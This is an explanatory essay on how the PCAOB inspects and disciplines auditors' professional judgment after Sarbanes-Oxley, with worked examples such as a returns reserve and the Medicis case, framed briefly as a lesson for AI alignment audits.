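# How regulators inspect and punish auditors' professional judgment after Sarbanes-Oxley, and what that offers AI alignment audits

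## What auditors judge, and who checked them before 2002

In a financial statement audit, an outside accounting firm examines the accounts that a company's management has prepared and gives an opinion, usually no more than a few pages long, on whether they present the company's finances fairly. American law requires companies with publicly traded shares to obtain an audit every year. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a regulator called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has reviewed a selection of finished audits to check whether the auditors had adequate grounds for their opinions. It can fine auditors or bar them from auditing public companies. The PCAOB answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets.

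An audit opinion rests on judgment, and investors see only the opinion. Repeating the audit would cost about as much as the first one and produce another opinion that also rests on judgment, so whoever checks an auditor needs a cheaper method. People who audit AI systems for harmful or hidden aims that the developer did not intend face a similar problem, with fewer agreed measures to rely on. Accounting has about half a century of experience with this problem, under two quite different regimes.

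### What the auditor has to decide

The PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), a standard on auditors' general duties, requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence short of certainty, and the standard doesn't set a percentage. A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. To reach reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers "sufficient appropriate evidence", meaning enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. An auditor who cannot get enough has to withhold an opinion or resign.

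Most of these terms are matters of degree. Auditors use professional judgment to decide what the standards leave open, which the PCAOB describes as applying training, knowledge and experience to reach well-reasoned conclusions about what the circumstances call for. They may not assume that management is honest, or that it is dishonest, and they may not accept evidence that is less than persuasive. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, is responsible for it and must determine that the team's significant judgments are appropriate and supported by the evidence. The team keeps working papers, also called the audit file, that record what it tested, what it found and why its conclusions follow.

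At many listed companies, mostly larger ones, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, meaning the company's procedures for keeping its accounts correct. One such procedure is a rule that the employee who approves a payment may not also record it. The auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are faults in these procedures serious enough that a material misstatement could go undetected. A company can have a material weakness even in a year when its figures are correct.

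### A reserve for returned goods

A hypothetical clothing retailer has a pre-tax profit of $50 million. On 31 December its customers can still return $200 million of goods, which we assume for simplicity are worth nothing once returned. Management has to estimate how much will come back and set aside a reserve for it. It picks 4 per cent, or $8 million. The return rates in the last three years were 4.3, 4.7 and 5.1 per cent, but management expects a new sizing guide on the website to reduce returns.

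The auditor finds little support for the sizing guide and concludes that the evidence fits anything from 4.5 to 5.5 per cent, which is $9 million to $11 million. Under PCAOB standards, the auditor treats the difference between management's $8 million and the nearest supportable figure as a misstatement, here $1 million. The auditor then decides whether the misstatement is material. Auditors often start with a threshold of about 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, a rule of thumb that no standard prescribes. For this company that is $2.5 million, so management's figure could stay. But if the team has found another $1.8 million of overstated profit elsewhere, the total is $2.8 million, which exceeds the threshold. Even $1 million might matter to investors if it let the company meet a profit forecast it would otherwise have missed.

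The auditor must also judge whether the range is sound. The auditor will not sign until late February, and by then the retailer will know how much of December's clothing came back in January. The standards on estimates allow the auditor to use such later events, test management's method, or build an independent estimate, so spending several days on January's records is, up to a point, a choice. Suppose the team finds returns running near 6 per cent. The supportable range might move to between 5.5 and 6.5 per cent, or $11 million to $13 million. The gap would then be $3 million, which is material on its own, and the auditor could not give a clean opinion unless management raised the reserve.

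Investors get a clean opinion if management does raise it, and much the same opinion if the team decides that three years of history is enough and never looks at January. Even the audited company's directors may know little more. The National Law Review's *Notes from an evening with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* reports that the audit feels like a black box to many directors.

Problems may come to light later, when a company issues a restatement to correct accounts it has already published. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) explains that researchers use restatements to measure audit quality because an error the auditor catches before publication never needs one. Restatements are a rough check on judgment. When a reserve proves too small, the old accounts were in error only if management overlooked or misused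 facts available when it set the figure. Many poor audits also lead to no restatement because the accounts happened to be right.

Reviewers are left with the working papers, which the PCAOB treats as the basis for reviewing the quality of an audit. A reviewer can read the retailer's file and ask why the team used only three years of history, without having to count returned coats. Until 2002, other accountants did these reviews.

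### Firms reviewing firms

In the mid-1970s, several well-publicised bankruptcies and reports that American companies had bribed foreign officials led Congress to hold hearings on whether auditors needed more regulation. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, described the profession's response in *The Accounting Profession* (2002). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national association, consulted the SEC and in 1977 created a section for firms that audited SEC-registered companies. Member firms had to undergo peer review, and a new Public Oversight Board monitored the arrangement on the public's behalf.

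By the end, about 1,200 firms belonged to the section and audited some 17,000 public companies, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). Every three years, another accounting firm reviewed each member firm. In the 2001–2002 round, KPMG reviewed Ernst & Young, Ernst & Young reviewed McGladrey & Pullen, and Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen. The reviewers examined the firm's quality control system, which covered areas such as staffing, training, independence and supervision. They looked at a sample of audits to find out whether the system was well designed and whether people followed it. The Public Oversight Board said explicitly that a clean ("unmodified") report gave no assurance about any individual audit.

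The programme did have some effect. McGladrey & Pullen received a modified report because of weak pre-issuance reviews at practices it had recently merged with, and in December 2001 the section expelled a small firm that had failed to carry out promised corrections. But in 2000 the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which the Public Oversight Board had appointed at the SEC's request, concluded that the quality control standards were so general that firms with weaker practices could still pass. The panel also wanted reviewers to regard the Public Oversight Board, rather than the reviewed firm, as their primary client, but the GAO reported that the AICPA refused.

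Discipline was weaker still. An AICPA committee inquired into alleged audit failures, but mainly to see whether the firm's system needed correcting. Cases against individual accountants went to the AICPA's ethics division, which could not issue subpoenas or compel testimony. The division waited for any lawsuit or government case to finish, in fairness to the accused member. That wait was generally two to three years, and the division then took about another 18 months. Its proceedings were confidential. It could order further training or suspend or revoke AICPA membership, but the state boards of accountancy controlled the accountant's licence. According to the GAO, the Panel on Audit Effectiveness had found that some of those boards lacked the money and the means to investigate.

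The profession also controlled the Public Oversight Board's funding. In January 2000 the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations of the auditor independence rules, which bar auditors from, among other things, owning shares in their clients. At the request of the SEC's chief accountant, the board was then preparing special reviews of independence controls at member firms. In May the AICPA section told the board that it would not pay for them. The firms agreed to a more limited set of reviews in June, but by January 2002 they had still not handed over documents that the board had requested in July 2001. In the meantime a new charter had capped the board's budget at $5.2 million a year. The board's chairman told the GAO that he had not supported the cap.

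### Enron, Andersen and the end of peer review for listed companies

In November 2001 Enron, a Houston energy trader and one of Arthur Andersen's largest clients, announced that it would restate its accounts for 1997 to 2000 and the first half of 2001. Deloitte was peer reviewing Andersen at the time and was less than a week from presenting its conclusions to Andersen's management. It extended the review, sampled audits at Andersen's Houston office and examined the firm's guidance on the kinds of transaction being restated. It then issued an unmodified report. Staff of the Public Oversight Board spent about 700 hours overseeing the review and agreed with the result. Andersen called it "the most extensive peer review in the firm's history" (CNN Money, 2002). Accounting Today's *Peer review* reports that Andersen's managing partner received a letter of congratulations that December, the month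 Enron went bankrupt.

Deloitte's reviewers never opened the Enron audits, because investors had already sued and peer review normally left out any audit under litigation. The rule protected firms from creating evidence for plaintiffs. It was arguably a more serious defect than a reviewer missing a problem, because it kept reviewers away from the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

Enron was one of many accounting failures. The book chapter *Scandal and reform* counts more than 300 earnings restatements in the United States during 2000 and 2001, and the SEC Historical Society traces the failures that raised doubts about auditors back to the 1965 collapse of Westec, a Houston oil and mining company. The Justice Department indicted Andersen for shredding documents about Enron, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice on 15 June 2002, as the Congressional Research Service's *Auditing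 and Its Regulators* records. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005, long after Andersen had stopped auditing public companies. Later in June 2002, WorldCom, a telecommunications company and another Andersen client, disclosed a larger fraud than Enron's, which WorldCom's own internal auditors had uncovered.

The Public Oversight Board had by then dissolved itself. On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a new oversight body that he had discussed with the profession but not with the board. Three days later the members voted to disband, comparing the decision to an auditor resigning from a client it can no longer audit. In parting, they recommended a regulator wholly independent of the profession, with subpoena power and funding from public companies, so that auditors could not cut off funding again. The board maintained to the end that peer review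 had improved firms' quality control systems.

### What Congress put in its place

President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002, and the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability* (2002) notes that some people described it as the most far-reaching securities law since the 1930s. Part of the worry in Congress, according to Kellogg Insight, was that auditors had become too close to the companies that hire and pay them. The Act left that arrangement alone and changed who watches the auditor. Title I of the U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) established the PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation with four functions:

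- Registration. A firm must register with the PCAOB before it may audit a listed company.
- Standard-setting. The PCAOB writes the rules for audits, quality control and independence, subject to SEC approval.
- Inspection. PCAOB staff review selected audits and the firm's quality control system.
- Discipline. The PCAOB investigates firms and individual accountants and can impose penalties, which the SEC may review.

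Congress put the PCAOB under the control of the SEC rather than the profession. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget. The Public Oversight Board had proposed a more insulated regulator. The chairmen of the SEC and the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary would have chosen its members jointly, and only a two-thirds vote of the members themselves could have removed one.

The PCAOB is funded by a compulsory levy, the accounting support fee, on listed companies and on the brokers and dealers whose audits it also oversees. In the first round, it set each company's share by market value, so the 1,000 largest paid 87 per cent of the total, while nearly two-thirds of the more than 8,500 companies paid $1,000 or less, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes Oxley hit*. For 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million and a levy of $306.0 million,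 of which brokers and dealers pay $25.7 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). Umesh (2026) reported in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the PCAOB has approved a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027. Both budgets are more than sixty times the old board's $5.2 million ceiling, without adjusting for inflation, though the comparison somewhat overstates the PCAOB's advantage because the old board only oversaw reviews that the firms themselves carried out.

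The standards changed much less than the people enforcing them. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the profession's own basic standards on an interim basis, including those on reasonable assurance and due care, and did not replace them until it adopted AS 1000 in 2024 (PCAOB, 2024). For two decades, public inspectors therefore judged auditors largely by principles that auditors had written. Peer review continues under the AICPA for firms whose clients are not listed.

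It was also unclear whether the new regime would do better. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, point out that peer reviewers bring expertise that an outside regulator may lack, and that public regulators can be short of money, slow, or open to capture and political pressure. Researchers have since tried to answer the question with data, in one case by comparing peer review reports with PCAOB reports. The PCAOB started in 2003 with limited inspections of the four largest firms. From 2004 it annually inspected every firm with more than 100 listed clients, and inspected smaller firms at least once every three years.

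## How inspectors review a finished audit

PCAOB inspectors begin after the auditor has signed the opinion and the company has published its accounts. The steps below follow the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*. The firm gets several chances to argue its case before the PCAOB publishes anything.

### Choosing the audits

The annual and three-year inspection cycles that began in 2004 still apply. In 2024 the PCAOB inspected 171 firms, 14 of them on the annual cycle, and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Inspectors usually review a firm's most recently completed audits, and the firm has no say in which ones they select.

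Inspectors choose most audits for risk and some at random. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits by KPMG, one of the four largest firms. Inspectors picked 48 for risk and 12 at random. The other four went to a "target team" that studies particular topics, which that year included audit work the firm had sent to offshore service centres. The PCAOB judges risk mostly by estimating how likely the accounts are to contain a material misstatement. Inspectors also consider the company's industry and size, any large operations in emerging markets, and the inspection history of the partner in charge, according to the *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021), which the Center for Audit Quality, an AICPA affiliate, wrote for the profession.

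The sample is small and deliberately unrepresentative. Elsewhere in the KPMG report, 17 companies are given as about 2 per cent of the firm's listed-company audits, so the 64 sampled audits are roughly 6 to 9 per cent of the total. All eight KPMG audits with the most serious kind of finding in 2025 came from the risk-based group, although four of the fifteen in 2023 did not.

Inspectors then choose a few focus areas in each audit. They prefer areas that are complex, large, at higher risk of misstatement or a source of repeated problems, and they add a few unpredictable choices. At KPMG they looked at revenue in 43 of the 64 audits, inventory in 20 and business acquisitions in 11. If they picked the clothing retailer's audit, they would probably review the papers on revenue, including those on the reserve for returned goods. They might not look at its leases or pension plan.

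### What the file has to show

For each focus area, inspectors read the working papers and interview the audit team. They may also speak to the chair of the company's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the audit. Otherwise they don't communicate with the company, as the Center for Audit Quality explains, and they have no direct access to its management or books. They work from the working papers, the auditors' explanations and the company's public disclosures.

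The PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, *AS 1215*, sets the rules for the file. Its main test is whether an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could understand from the file what the team did, when and how extensively, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and on what dates. An experienced auditor is one who has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry and its accounting and auditing issues.

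The standard requires auditors to write down more when an area needs more judgment, and gives accounting estimates as an example. In the retailer's case, the file would need more than a table of three years' return rates with the note "reserve appears reasonable". It would need to show how the team arrived at a range of 4.5 to 5.5 per cent and why it gave little weight to the sizing guide. It should probably also explain why the team thought it could do without January's returns.

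The auditor must also keep evidence that contradicts the final conclusion. If a junior member of the team had noticed that January's returns were running near 6 per cent and the partner had given this little weight, the figures would have to stay in the file, along with the work the team did in response. If the two had disagreed about the final conclusion, the file would have to record the disagreement and the basis for settling it. A reviewer who cannot question management needs these records, because almost any opinion would look sound if the file held only the evidence supporting it.

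Auditors must finish the necessary work and the supervisors' reviews before they release their report. They then assemble the final file, and the PCAOB cut the time allowed for this from 45 days to 14 when it adopted AS 1000. For firms that reported on more than 100 listed companies in 2024, the new limit covers audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. For all other firms, it covers years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so those with clients whose years end in December will first have to meet it in early 2027. The next amendments to the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, due on 15 December 2026, do not change the deadline. Bramwell's *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* reports an argument that the shorter period leaves less time for improper changes to the file.

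After the deadline, the auditor may add to the file but may not delete anything. Each addition must state when it was made, who made it and why. The firm must keep the file for seven years.

If it emerges after the deadline that the team may have skipped a procedure, the auditor has to show with "persuasive other evidence" that the team did enough. An oral explanation may clarify written evidence but doesn't count by itself. A partner who tells an inspector that the team discussed January's returns at length would therefore need an email, a spreadsheet or some other record of the discussion. The rule makes it difficult to invent a justification afterwards, but it also means that a team that thought carefully and wrote little can end up in the same position as one that hardly thought at all.

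### From a question to a published finding

When inspectors believe something is missing, they discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents. If that doesn't resolve the issue, they send the firm a comment form, a written statement of the possible deficiency. The firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the issue in the inspection report.

The firm next receives a draft of the whole report and has 30 days to respond to the board. It can object on any ground, such as that the inspectors misread the file or read more into a standard than it requires. The board can change anything its staff wrote, and the report becomes final when a majority of the board approves it. The PCAOB attaches the firm's response, leaving out any passages for which it has granted confidential treatment and any comments on the nonpublic parts of the report.

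This process takes time. Most of the KPMG audits covered financial years ending in 2024, and the final report is dated 21 May 2026. For a client with a December year-end, the auditor would normally have signed the 2025 opinion before investors could read about faults in the 2024 audit.

A final report can contain four kinds of finding:

- Part I.A lists audits in which, in the PCAOB's view, the firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion at the time it issued the audit report. The opinion in question may be the one on the accounts, the one on internal control, or both.
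- Part I.B lists other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules, apart from those on independence, where the PCAOB does not conclude that the opinion lacked support. In one KPMG audit, for example, the team failed to assemble the final file on time.
- Part I.C lists apparent breaches of the independence rules, including any that the firm found itself and reported to the inspectors. KPMG reported 19, seven of which related to investments in audit clients.
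- Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control system. The PCAOB initially keeps this part private.

The PCAOB doesn't name the companies. It calls them "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on, and usually gives the industry.

Part I.A gets most of the attention. Twenty per cent of the audits inspected in 2024 at the "Big Four" (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) had at least one Part I.A finding, and results improved greatly in 2025, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

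A Part I.A finding does not mean that the accounts were wrong, which inspectors usually can't tell from the material they have. When an inspection leads a company to restate its accounts, or an auditor to withdraw or revise its opinion on internal control, the PCAOB puts the audit in a separate category within Part I.A for incorrect opinions. KPMG had no audits in that category in 2025. A finding also does not establish that the firm has broken the law or deserves a penalty.

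The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the profession, stresses that the reliability of the accounts is often not in question and that the auditor may just have needed to do more to support its conclusions. In the PCAOB update, staff point out that nobody could have relied on the opinion as reasonable assurance when the auditor signed it. Both points can be true of the same audit. If the retailer's auditor had accepted management's 4 per cent without checking it, the opinion would have lacked support even if exactly 4 per cent of the clothes had been returned.

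### A valuation at a KPMG client

One of the eight KPMG audits in Part I.A was the firm's first audit of Issuer D, a financial company. The company had to estimate the fair value of certain assets, roughly the price they would fetch in an orderly sale, and hired a specialist to help. KPMG had classed this area as a significant risk, one that needed special attention.

KPMG chose to test the company's own process, which is one of the methods the standards allow for auditing an estimate. According to the PCAOB, KPMG's team read the specialist's memorandum and compared certain assumptions with the company's valuation policy. The team also assessed the specialist's knowledge, skill, ability and relationship with the company.

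The inspectors found that KPMG had not evaluated whether the significant assumptions were reasonable. The company had developed those assumptions and the specialist had used them, so even a correct calculation would depend on management's figures. The inspectors also found that KPMG had checked the specialist's credentials and ties to the company but had done nothing else to test the specialist's work as evidence.

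The PCAOB doesn't say what the assets or the assumptions were, but a hypothetical case shows the gap. Suppose one asset was a payment of $100 million due in five years, management discounted it at 7 per cent a year, and the company's policy allowed 6 to 9 per cent. The asset would appear in the accounts at about $71 million, and an auditor who only compared the rate with the policy would find nothing wrong. But if buyers were demanding 11 per cent for similar risks, the payment would be worth only about $59 million. To find that out, the auditor would have to look beyond the company's documents, for instance at recent sales of similar assets, or ask the audit firm's valuation staff to work out a range.

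The inspectors said KPMG had done too little with its chosen method to support its conclusion. They did not dispute the conclusion itself, object to the method, propose a different value or claim that the company had overvalued the assets. The disagreement was about how much evidence is enough. Because the PCAOB gives no amounts, a reader can't tell how much the valuation mattered to the accounts as a whole.

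In a July 2026 report on Ernst & Young, the PCAOB (2026) describes a similar case, in which the accounting depended on management's intentions. A technology company had recorded no deferred tax liability on certain foreign earnings because it considered them indefinitely invested in its subsidiaries abroad. The inspectors found that Ernst & Young had evaluated the evidence of specific reinvestment plans only by asking management about them. An auditor can't observe an intention, but it can ask for budgets, board minutes or investment plans that would exist if the intention were real. Here too, the inspectors did not claim that the company was about to bring the money home.

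### Taking a finding to the SEC

An audit firm that still disagrees with the final report can ask the SEC to review it under Rule 140. The audit firm has 30 days from receiving the report to make the request, according to *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026), a client alert from King & Spalding, a law firm that represents auditors before the SEC and the PCAOB. The audit firm must already have objected to the finding in writing at the draft stage, unless the finding was not in the draft.

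The SEC then has 30 days to decide whether to take the case. If it does, the PCAOB has 15 days to respond. The SEC must rule within 75 days of accepting the case unless it has good cause to take longer. A firm that uses all of its time can keep a finding out of public view for about four and a half months, even if it loses. In the meantime, the PCAOB publishes the rest of the report with the disputed passages blacked out.

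The SEC will reject or change a finding only if it is "arbitrary and capricious" or otherwise inconsistent with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Broadly, the PCAOB needs only a rational basis for the finding, even if the SEC would have decided differently. In a dispute over how much evidence was enough, both sides will often have a rational basis. The firm usually has a better chance when it objects earlier to the board, which can change a finding simply because it disagrees with its staff. King & Spalding report that two SEC officials acknowledged in May 2026 that the test was a "high hurdle". The law firm still encouraged auditors to consider more challenges, and some audit firms have recently brought them.

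### Repairing the audit

The firm must follow up on a Part I.A finding because investors may still be relying on the opinion. PCAOB standard AS 2901 governs whether the firm must now perform the procedures it omitted. After the finding on Issuer D, for example, KPMG could have gone back to test the assumptions. If a team did the work at the time but didn't record it, the firm can try to prove that and add the missing documentation under AS 1215.

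The extra work may confirm the original opinion, or it may uncover a material misstatement or material weakness that the auditor missed. The audit firm may then need to tell the company's management that the accounts or the report on internal control should change, and take steps to stop people relying on the old audit report. The company may have to restate its accounts, and the auditor may have to reissue its opinion. Companies correct some errors less prominently, by adjusting the earlier figures in a later filing. One company did this after work connected with KPMG's 2023 inspection, and one did after work connected with the 2024 inspection.

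Firms often start these repairs before the inspection report comes out, so a published finding may describe a problem the firm has already fixed. Inspectors check a sample of the repairs. If a firm does too little, the PCAOB can criticise its quality control system or open a disciplinary case. Inspectors can also refer a matter directly to the PCAOB's enforcement division, the SEC or other authorities.

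### Repairing the firm

For Part II, inspectors look at the nature, significance and frequency of the deficiencies across the audits they have reviewed, and at possible underlying causes. A single untested valuation may be one team's mistake, but if several teams at the same firm accept management's assumptions without testing them, the cause is more likely to be the firm's training, guidance or supervision.

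Inspectors also examine the firm itself. They may interview its leaders, read partners' personnel files and study how the firm evaluates, pays and disciplines its partners, to see whether good auditing counts for as much as winning business. They review how the firm decides which clients to accept. If the firm's internal reviewers have already examined an audit in the PCAOB's sample, inspectors may compare the two sets of results, which shows whether the firm can find its own mistakes. This work is likely to grow, since the PCAOB's chair plans to focus inspections less on individual files and more on these firm-wide systems, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*.

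A criticism goes into Part II of the inspection report when the inspectors' evidence indicates that the firm's quality control system does not give reasonable assurance that its people will follow professional standards. If the firm addresses the criticism to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the report's date, the Act bars the PCAOB from ever publishing it.

The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023), a paper by inspection staff, explains how the remediation period works. Staff expect a firm that is inspected every year to send them a written plan within 60 days, and encourage other firms to do so within six months. At the end of the period, they assess whether the firm has changed anything since the faulty audits and whether the change addresses the criticism. They also assess how well the firm designed the change, how much of it was in operation by the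 deadline, and whether it is working or can be expected to work. They then make a recommendation to the board, which decides.

A firm doesn't always have to finish its repairs within the year. The board looks for good faith and reasonable progress, and staff will give credit for a longer project if the firm could not have completed it sooner and has a credible timetable. Staff are stricter when a criticism recurs, for example in two consecutive reports. A firm that responded to the last criticism with a training course will probably need to do more than repeat it. Poor results in the next inspection count against a firm, but strong repair efforts can outweigh them.

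Firms whose cases the board decided in 2024 had submitted an average of two draft responses and received comments from the staff. According to the PCAOB, the board ruled on 101 inspection reports that year. It was satisfied on every criticism in about 66 per cent of them, and in the rest the firm had failed to fix at least one.

A firm that fails has 30 days to ask the SEC to review the decision. Unless the SEC overturns it, the PCAOB publishes the criticism by reissuing the original inspection report with the withheld passages included. On 26 March 2026, for instance, the PCAOB (2026) released an expanded version of an earlier report because the firm had not dealt with certain quality control problems in time.

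## How a regulator punishes a bad judgment

The PCAOB can't fine or bar anyone based on an inspection report. It has to bring a disciplinary case, which has its own staff, rules of proof and route of appeal. It must show that a particular firm or person broke a particular rule and, for the heavier penalties, how blameworthy the conduct was.

### Bringing a case

Section 105 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which OpenJurist's *15 USC 7215* reproduces, allows the PCAOB to investigate any possible breach of the Act, the PCAOB's rules, professional standards or the securities laws on audit reports. It can investigate whether it learned of the problem from its inspectors or from another source. Its enforcement staff can require auditors to testify and hand over working papers. They can also ask the audited company for documents, but they need a subpoena from the SEC to compel it to provide them. An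 auditor can lose the right to audit public companies just for refusing to cooperate.

If the board decides to go ahead, it brings specific charges and the accused can defend themselves at a hearing. Enforcement staff must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the violation occurred, meaning that it more likely than not did. To impose a sanction, the board must identify each act or omission and the provision it violated, and justify the penalty. Few cases reach this stage. Of the 37 actions the PCAOB completed in 2025, 36 were settlements, according to *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, an annual count by the consultancy Cornerstone Research.

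The hearing is private unless the board finds good cause to open it and the parties consent, so an accused auditor can keep it closed. The documents are also confidential, and investors who sue the auditor can't obtain them from the PCAOB. The board publishes a sanction only once it can take effect. An accused firm or auditor can ask the SEC to review the decision, which automatically suspends the sanction until the SEC orders otherwise. The accused can then appeal the SEC's decision to a federal appeals court.

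A contested case can take more than a decade. The board investigated Mark Laccetti, an Ernst & Young partner, over an audit of 2004 accounts. In a filing with the SEC, he recounts that enforcement staff questioned him for four days in late 2007 and refused to let a technical expert attend to help his lawyers. The board brought charges in October 2009 and later fined and barred him, and the SEC upheld the sanctions. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington threw them out because the staff had refused to let the expert attend. It did not decide whether his auditing had been sound.

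A PCAOB board member argued in the *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* that the automatic suspension limits the regulator's ability to get bad actors "off the street quickly", and that the SEC is sometimes better placed to act.

### How much fault the Act requires

Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable auditor would. Recklessness is roughly an extreme departure from ordinary care that ignores an obvious danger. Section 105 groups recklessness with intentional and knowing conduct, and it allows the same sanctions for repeated negligence if each instance led to a violation.

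| Fault | Maximum fine per violation | Other sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| A single negligent violation | $100,000 for a person, $2 million for a firm | Censure, compulsory training, other sanctions in PCAOB rules |
| Repeated negligence, recklessness, or intentional or knowing conduct | $750,000 for a person, $15 million for a firm | All of the above, plus suspending or revoking a firm's registration, suspending or barring a person, and limiting what either may do |

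These are the amounts Congress enacted. The current limits are higher because the SEC adjusts them for inflation.

In the clothing retailer's case, the partner signed the opinion without taking into account January's returns, which were running near 6 per cent. The possible sanctions depend on why the returns were left out, even though the opinion and the reserve would be the same either way. If the team never thought to look, the partner was at most negligent, and for one such lapse the PCAOB could impose a fine, a censure or training, but not a bar. If a junior auditor had shown the partner the figures and the partner had told the team to leave them out, the PCAOB could argue recklessness or worse and seek a bar.

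### Negligence and Rule 3502

Some duties, such as running a quality control system, belong to the firm. PCAOB Rule 3502 covers individuals who contribute to a firm's violation. For almost two decades it applied only if the individual had been at least reckless. A firm could therefore be penalized for negligence while the executive whose carelessness caused the violation could not be penalized under this rule. In June 2024 the board voted to lower the threshold to negligence, and the SEC approved the change that August.

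Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, opposed the rule in the SEC's *Three from the PCAOB*. She feared that auditors would become too cautious if regulators could second-guess them with "the clarity found only in hindsight analysis", and that some might avoid quality control jobs or leave the profession. The PCAOB had said it did not mean to punish isolated, good-faith errors of professional judgment, but it had also insisted on being able to bring a case over a single negligent act. Peirce asked what would stop the PCAOB from using the rule against a well-intentioned auditor on a complex audit where reasonable people could disagree.

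She also thought the change was unnecessary. The SEC, the state accountancy boards and the firms themselves could already act against negligent individuals, and the PCAOB predicted in its own economic analysis that the change would add only two or three cases a year. The PCAOB answered that a second regulator makes it more likely that someone will detect and punish the conduct, and that people who can be held liable may take more care over quality control.

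The forecast of two or three cases makes the benefit look small, but it also means that very few auditors would ever face a charge. Peirce's objection therefore depends on auditors changing their behaviour in response to a remote risk. They might, since even a censure is public and could damage a career, though section 105 still rules out barring an auditor for a single negligent act. The new threshold took effect in autumn 2024. The PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026) lists amendments to its quality control standard in September 2026, but no change to Rule 3502 between then and late November.

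### The Medicis audits

The PCAOB's 2012 order against Ernst & Young also concerned a reserve for returned goods. Medicis Pharmaceutical sold skin treatments and other drugs through distributors, who could return products that had expired or were about to. For most of the returns it expected, Medicis set aside only the cost of replacing the product, although accounting rules required it to set aside the full sales price.

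Suppose a distributor pays $100 for a tube of cream that costs $10 to make, and the company expects 10,000 tubes to come back. The reserve is $100,000 at replacement cost and $1 million at the sales price, so using replacement cost leaves an extra $900,000 in the company's reported revenue.

Medicis justified the lower figure with an accounting exemption that did not cover products returned by resellers, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The exemption was for exchanges and came from FAS 48, the standard on sales with a right of return. Roughly, a customer who swaps an item for another of the same kind, quality and price has not returned anything. By that reasoning, when a distributor swaps an old tube for a fresh one, the seller would seem to lose only the cost of making another tube.

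The argument had some economic basis. A federal court ruling in the shareholders' lawsuit, *In re Medicis Pharmaceutical Corp. Securities Litigation* (Justia's copy), describes replacement cost as reflecting the actual economic impact of the exchanges. The court found that the error mainly moved revenue from one year to another. For example, Medicis overstated revenue by $37.2 million in 2003 and understated it by $44 million in 2006. Such shifts still matter a good deal to investors who want to know whether sales are growing.

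The PCAOB (2012) had two main complaints about Ernst & Young's work. The first was that the auditors of the 2005 accounts accepted the company's rationale for the reserve when they knew, or should have known, that the audit evidence did not support it. Two months after that audit, Ernst & Young staff who had not worked on it reviewed the file and noticed that the rationale conflicted with both the accounting rules and the firm's own guidance on sales with a right of return. The firm then consulted internally and came up with a different rationale for the same reserve, but the board found that the new rationale was flawed too.

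The consultation is probably the most damaging part of the case, because after the firm's own reviewers rejected the original reason for the conclusion, the partners replaced the reason and kept the conclusion. That is harder to excuse than misreading a difficult accounting rule, which an auditor can do in good faith.

The board's second complaint concerned the 2006 and 2007 audits. Medicis had adopted a new method for estimating its year-end reserve. The auditors did too little to test the key assumptions and relied too heavily on management's statement that they were reasonable. Inspectors found much the same fault in KPMG's audit of Issuer D, but it led only to a published finding.

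PCAOB inspectors questioned the reserve in 2008. Ernst & Young then concluded that the accounting was wrong, and Medicis restated its accounts. The board opened the disciplinary case in March 2011 and wanted a public hearing, but none of the accused consented. They settled in February 2012 without admitting or denying the findings, so no hearing put the board's version to the test. The sanctions were:

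- Ernst & Young: a censure and a $2 million fine, the PCAOB's largest up to then.
- Jeffrey Anderson, who led the 2005 and 2007 audits and took part in the consultation: a $50,000 fine and a bar, with the right to ask the board to lift it after two years.
- Robert Thibault, the independent review partner for 2005 and 2006, who also took part in the consultation: a $25,000 fine and a bar, with the right to ask after one year.
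- Ronald Butler, who led the 2006 audit and agreed with the consultation's conclusion: a $25,000 fine and a censure.
- Thomas Christie, the second partner on the 2007 audit: a censure.

Under section 105, the two bars imply that the board saw something worse than a single careless mistake. Its main charge also relied little on hindsight. Ernst & Young had the information that undermined the reserve in its own files by 2006, and the board did not fault the firm because more cream came back than expected. But the restatement came before the charges, so it's impossible to tell whether the board would have pursued the partners without one.

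### Bad files and the firm's own duty

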